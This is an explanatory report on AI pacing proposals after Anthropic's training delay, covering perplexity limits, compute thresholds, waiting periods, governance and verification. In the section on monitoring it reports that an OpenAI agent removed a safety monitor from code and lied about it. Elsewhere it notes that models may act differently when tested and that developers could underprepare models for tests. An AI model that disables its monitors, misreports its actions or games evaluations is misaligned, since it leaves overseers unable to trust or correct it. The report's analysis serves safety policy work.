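Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Waiting should hurt Anthropic more than Google or Meta. Almost all of its revenue comes from AI tools, and it has no advertising business to fall back on, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes. But it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell while the next generation was delayed.

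Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that investors like caution, because index funds had to buy the shares that day as MSCI added them to its global indexes, and the prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier. Still, the rise weakens the claim that a listed company can't announce a delay without its share price falling.

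Anthropic's rivals carried on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and online reactions that is less reliable than the other accounts. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind also credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains the day before Amodei's essay appeared. Anthropic's delay did not visibly lead Google to slow down, which fits the main case in Gan's model, though this does not prove that Google would have refused if asked.

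The 14-day wait is probably a smaller sacrifice than the six weeks. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months and stopped all research during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lengthen it by 50 to 75%. The true effect is smaller, because researchers can still use the previous model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. The exemption is hard to define precisely, since some training improves both safety and capability.

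### Shareholders and the next delay

Anthropic was still a private company when it decided to delay. It went public on 19 November, so it will have to answer to outside shareholders for later decisions. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts said that commercial demands could cloud safety decisions that might lower the share price, such as holding back a risky model.

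The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. But all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests. The founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees' control. Each founder holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and the staff together hold about $232 billion, so both groups would have a large financial stake in the decision.

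*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, which the company used to count as its closest ally. In January, Anthropic will have to start pretraining or extend the delay. If by then it has promised its evaluators that it will meet a definite standard, they could at least report whether it started pretraining before meeting that standard.

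## Could one shared measure of capability slow every developer together?

When Anthropic decides in January whether to start pretraining, it will have to guess how far its rivals have got. A limit that bound every developer would make that guess matter less, since nobody would fall behind by stopping at the limit. In Gan's model, a common rule also reduces the danger far more than restraint by one company. Developers would need a shared measure to set such a limit, and on 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor AI better.

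### The measure and OpenAI's figures

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. To test it, researchers take a text of $N$ tokens that they kept out of training and note the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

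Take a sentence of three words, each of them one token. If the model gave the right words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is

$$\frac{0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079}{3} = 1.386$$

The perplexity is $e^{1.386} = 4$, so the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice between four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

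OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which Pachocki made his proposal, gives log-perplexities for code from the company's codebase. The post's main text doesn't state the base of the logarithm. Machine learning researchers normally use natural logarithms, as in the formula above, but the table also shows what the figures would mean in base 2. The percentages are geometric averages of the probability the model gives to the right token.

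| Model | Log-perplexity | Natural log | Base 2 | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 50% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 53% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | 59% | New results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | 62% | Unknown |

The steps look small because they are averages over single tokens. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70, in natural logarithms, makes each correct token about 6% more probable, but it makes a passage of 100 tokens about 400 times more probable.

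Pachocki thinks pretraining gives a model its abilities and later training mostly brings them out. If so, perplexity should stay informative after today's benchmarks have become too easy for models. It would also measure progress whether people or AI made it. He expects that AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. OpenAI's curve already steepened in 2026, though the company attributes most of that to long-term research and spending on chips.

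### The limit and the monitoring milestone

Pachocki asks developers to decide how they will evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how they will look for holes in the argument that such a model is safe, before anyone uses one. Separately, he proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", but doesn't say where they should be set. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then agree on the next limit.

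His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These monitors help only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was already harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In October OpenAI said that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

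The milestone will need to be defined as precisely as the limit. A new monitor might catch 60% of hidden misbehaviour or 99%, and if the developers waiting to continue decide what rate is good enough, they will be tempted to accept the first monitor that works at all.

Perplexity has a practical advantage as a stopping rule. Developers can forecast it from small trial runs and watch it fall during training, so a company could stop before the model reached the limit. Most tests of dangerous abilities come only after a model has acquired them.

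### Different texts and different tokens

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but pointed out that a model's score depends on the data, the training methods and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole file of code, but one model's tokenizer splits the file into 10% more tokens. That model's total error is the same but is spread over more tokens, so it scores 0.69 when the other scores 0.76. Its score falls inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, even though it predicts the file no better than the other model.

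This may have affected OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, so uncorrected figures would make progress look slower than it was.

Dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes, instead of by the number of tokens, removes this problem. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI reported its results on code because those are the numbers it relies on most, but Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Rivals can't test their models on OpenAI's private code, and OpenAI's models may have an advantage on it if they have seen other code by the same engineers. A fair test would need a new text that no developer had trained on, with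 an agreed mixture of code, languages and subjects. A company whose models were best at code would want a different mixture from one whose models were best at Chinese.

Pachocki admits figures are hard to compare across companies and thinks openness would help companies find a way to compare them. Mowshowitz doesn't mind if the first figures can't be compared, because he mainly wants to see how each company's models change over time. A record of those changes would still show a rival speeding up, but not who was ahead.

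### Gains after pretraining

A more serious problem is that a model can become much more capable without any change in perplexity, as Pachocki himself says of chain-of-thought reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI made nearly all of its progress in that time by training models further after pretraining and teaching them to reason.

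If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's 0.91, the limit would, on Mowshowitz's reading, have allowed every reasoning model up to GPT-5.2. It might still have stopped GPT-4.5, which was larger and did better on perplexity than GPT-5.2, even though it was less capable.

A shared limit on pretraining would have worked better in 2026, because pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz sees a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. But if a binding limit kept a company from gaining through better pretraining, the company would move its researchers to reasoning, much as the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shifts effort toward the tasks that are rewarded.

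A company could also relabel its training to avoid the limit. Pachocki notes that new methods can blur the line between phases of training. A company might end "pretraining" just above the limit and continue with similar data under another name. The other measurements he wants would have to detect this, so they would have to be good enough to serve as limits themselves.

### What a given figure means

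Even a perfectly comparable figure would do little to predict danger. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point in reply. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity can't predict what an agent will do once it has access to other software. He would rather test whether models complete dangerous tasks and stay within their permissions.

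No one knows the lowest possible figure either, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If the floor were 0.30, the same step would remove about a sixth. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so limits set at equal intervals would allow increasingly large jumps.

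These are good reasons not to treat any figure as safe, but weaker reasons to reject a limit altogether, since a rough limit can gain time without marking the exact point of danger. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible pacing schemes, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Another METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently, which a limit on chips would miss.

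### One more number to lead

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they would need the private code and the model as it was at the end of pretraining, before later training changed its predictions. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of held-out data.

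Publication also gives companies a new number to compete on. Frontier developers usually guard these figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Investors and recruits could now read a lower figure as a lead, and Pachocki has told them to expect transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which makes that range a tempting target. He accepts that rivals will see more clearly where OpenAI stands. Models of racing companies suggest that whether this knowledge makes rivals less careful depends on trust and monitoring.

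A company would want a low figure to rank well but a high one to stay within a capability limit. It could raise its figure by testing an early version of its model, or by choosing text unlike its training data. The two incentives would check each other only if the company had to publish the same figure to everyone, because a figure raised to meet the limit would then make it look weaker to investors.

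### Compute, evaluations, automation and waiting

Four other measures could support a common limit. The table compares them with perplexity.

| Measure | Comparable | Hard to game | Checkable | Tied to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Only on the same text, per byte | Weak: later training escapes it | Only with the pretrained model | Loosely |
| Training compute | Yes, with common counting rules | Weak: better methods escape it | Best of the five | Loosely |
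| Capability evaluations | Yes, if one body runs them | Moderate, with private tests | With access to unreleased models | Most directly |
| R&D Automation Index | No | Weak: the company rates itself | Only from internal records | To self-improvement |
| Waiting period | Yes, in days | Depends on definitions and exemptions | From records of model use | To self-improvement |

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. Chips and electricity leave records outside the company,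 so compute is easier to check than anything that happens inside a model.

But the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. If training methods doubled in efficiency each year, a fixed compute ceiling would allow the equivalent of eight times as much compute after three years. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measure of risk.

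Like perplexity, compute rules account poorly for later training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer. For a time, reasoning offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Models with the same pretraining compute can also differ widely, so when Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used compute to predict benchmark scores in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they estimated the score that the best models reach with a given amount.

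The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends limiting how companies divide their chips by setting minimum allocations of compute, which the government would adjust as capabilities grew. Like the common rule in Gan's model, this would restrict the research that makes models more capable. The government would still need a measure of capability to adjust the minimums, and the project suggests a combined score such as Epoch AI's index, with some private tests to make gaming harder.

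Capability evaluations are the only measure in the table that tests directly for dangerous abilities, and Amodei and Anthropic prefer them. But the results depend heavily on the choice of tests, as the two-to-eight-month range in estimates of China's lag showed. A developer could underprepare a model for a test it wanted the model to fail, and the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as perplexity falls. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

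Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. In September 2026, Anthropic put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. The index could give early warning that AI was about to speed up its own development. Measures of output come later. METR (2026) points out that an acceleration in capabilities is visible only in finished models, and that analysts must then separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing power.

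However, companies could easily satisfy a limit based on this index. An engineer who approved each of Claude's plans might count as leading work that Claude did almost entirely. Companies also divide research into projects in different ways, so 26% at Anthropic might be 15% or 40% at Google. Giving every company's AI agents the same research problems would be fairer. METR proposes a measure of this kind, which it calls an expenditure horizon, and demonstrates it on NanoGPT, a small program for training language models.

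A waiting period avoids the need to measure capability precisely. In his November essay, Amodei proposes that a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people understanding or taking part. Researchers would get time to study each model first (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

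"Significantly greater" is harder to define consistently than a number of days. A company could release ten small upgrades to its researchers, none of them significant alone. It could also describe capability work as safety work, which is exempt.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time such rules would gain. He generously assumed that the 60 to 90 days applied from January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

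| Rule | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The pattern makes sense because researchers always work with models one waiting period old. The first milestone therefore slips by about that period, and the delay grows as AI does more of the research. By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's 14-day experiment could therefore matter more than the widely reported pretraining delay, if Anthropic continues it and others adopt it.

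### Agreement or law

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the safeguards for the first should concern monitorability. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" but would use it alongside other evaluations.

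OpenAI relies on developers to agree on these standards so that the more cautious ones don't fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman had asked countries to adopt shared standards at the UN Security Council in September, so OpenAI isn't against a role for governments, but it hasn't explained what that role would be here.

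Amodei wants legislation, and in June he called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay goes further, proposing that companies assess the risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and that the authorities be able to block any of these steps. An agency would also set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for these thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Amodei is no more specific than OpenAI on the central question of where to stop.

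He argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone. Even if each of six developers had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all six kept it would be only 53%.

Competition law is another obstacle to a private agreement. Rivals who promise each other not to train better models may violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, because their promise closely resembles an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, and that companies may need the government's involvement or a new exemption from Congress. OpenAI's plan may therefore need a law even if every developer wants to join.

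A law can also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that one proposed US framework required CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate models before release but didn't let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a company facing an understaffed agency would only have to wait. The blocking power Amodei supports would fix the first problem, but the agency would still need enough skilled people to use it. Lifland supports the power too, though he thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

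Pacing has plenty of support in principle. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* reports that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop the tools for it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. Yet at the start of December there was no common limit. OpenAI had published its curve without binding itself to a figure. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer accepting the proposal, and Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other companies. Anthropic had begun its 14-day wait alone, as an experiment.

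### Verifying a common limit

For a perplexity limit to work, an evaluator would first have to know about every large training run. Companies could report how much computing each data centre did, and officials could compare the reports with chip sales and electricity use. The essay Keep the Future Human proposes that hardware capable of $10^{18}$ operations a second should also need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data about its use. At that speed, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take more than three years. To finish it secretly in three months, a company would have to hide about thirteen times as much hardware.

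The evaluator would then have to make sure it was testing the right model. A company could record a digital fingerprint of the model at the end of pretraining, so that nobody could substitute a weaker version, and then run the model on a secret text while the evaluator watched. The text would have to be long. If the error on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, a sample of 10,000 independent tokens gives a standard error of 0.015, which is three-quarters of the width of the range from 0.68 to 0.70. A million independent tokens would reduce it to 0.0015. The evaluator would need more than that because tokens from the same file tend to be similarly easy or hard to predict.

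Because perplexity doesn't capture reasoning, somebody would also have to track what the company did with the model afterwards. Embedded evaluators such as METR are best placed to do this. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contains the company's perplexity figures, although he has no inside information. If he is right, METR could confirm whether Anthropic was within a limit without publishing the company's perplexity curve. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that companies still withhold some of the access they promised evaluators, to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see every training run can't certify that they all stayed within the limit.

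Inspectors inside companies would be much harder to arrange between countries. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues explain that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the US to speed up work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement. Perplexity has an advantage here because many of China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can run them on a secret text and calculate their scores without permission. But the released version has often had further training, which changes its predictions, so the test would work properly only where the developer had also released the pretrained model, and it couldn't measure models kept private.

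A limit that bound only American companies might still be worth having before such an agreement exists. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A US-only limit on computing power would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Lifland, however, thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress. On that view, a limit that excluded China would have to end long before the work was done.
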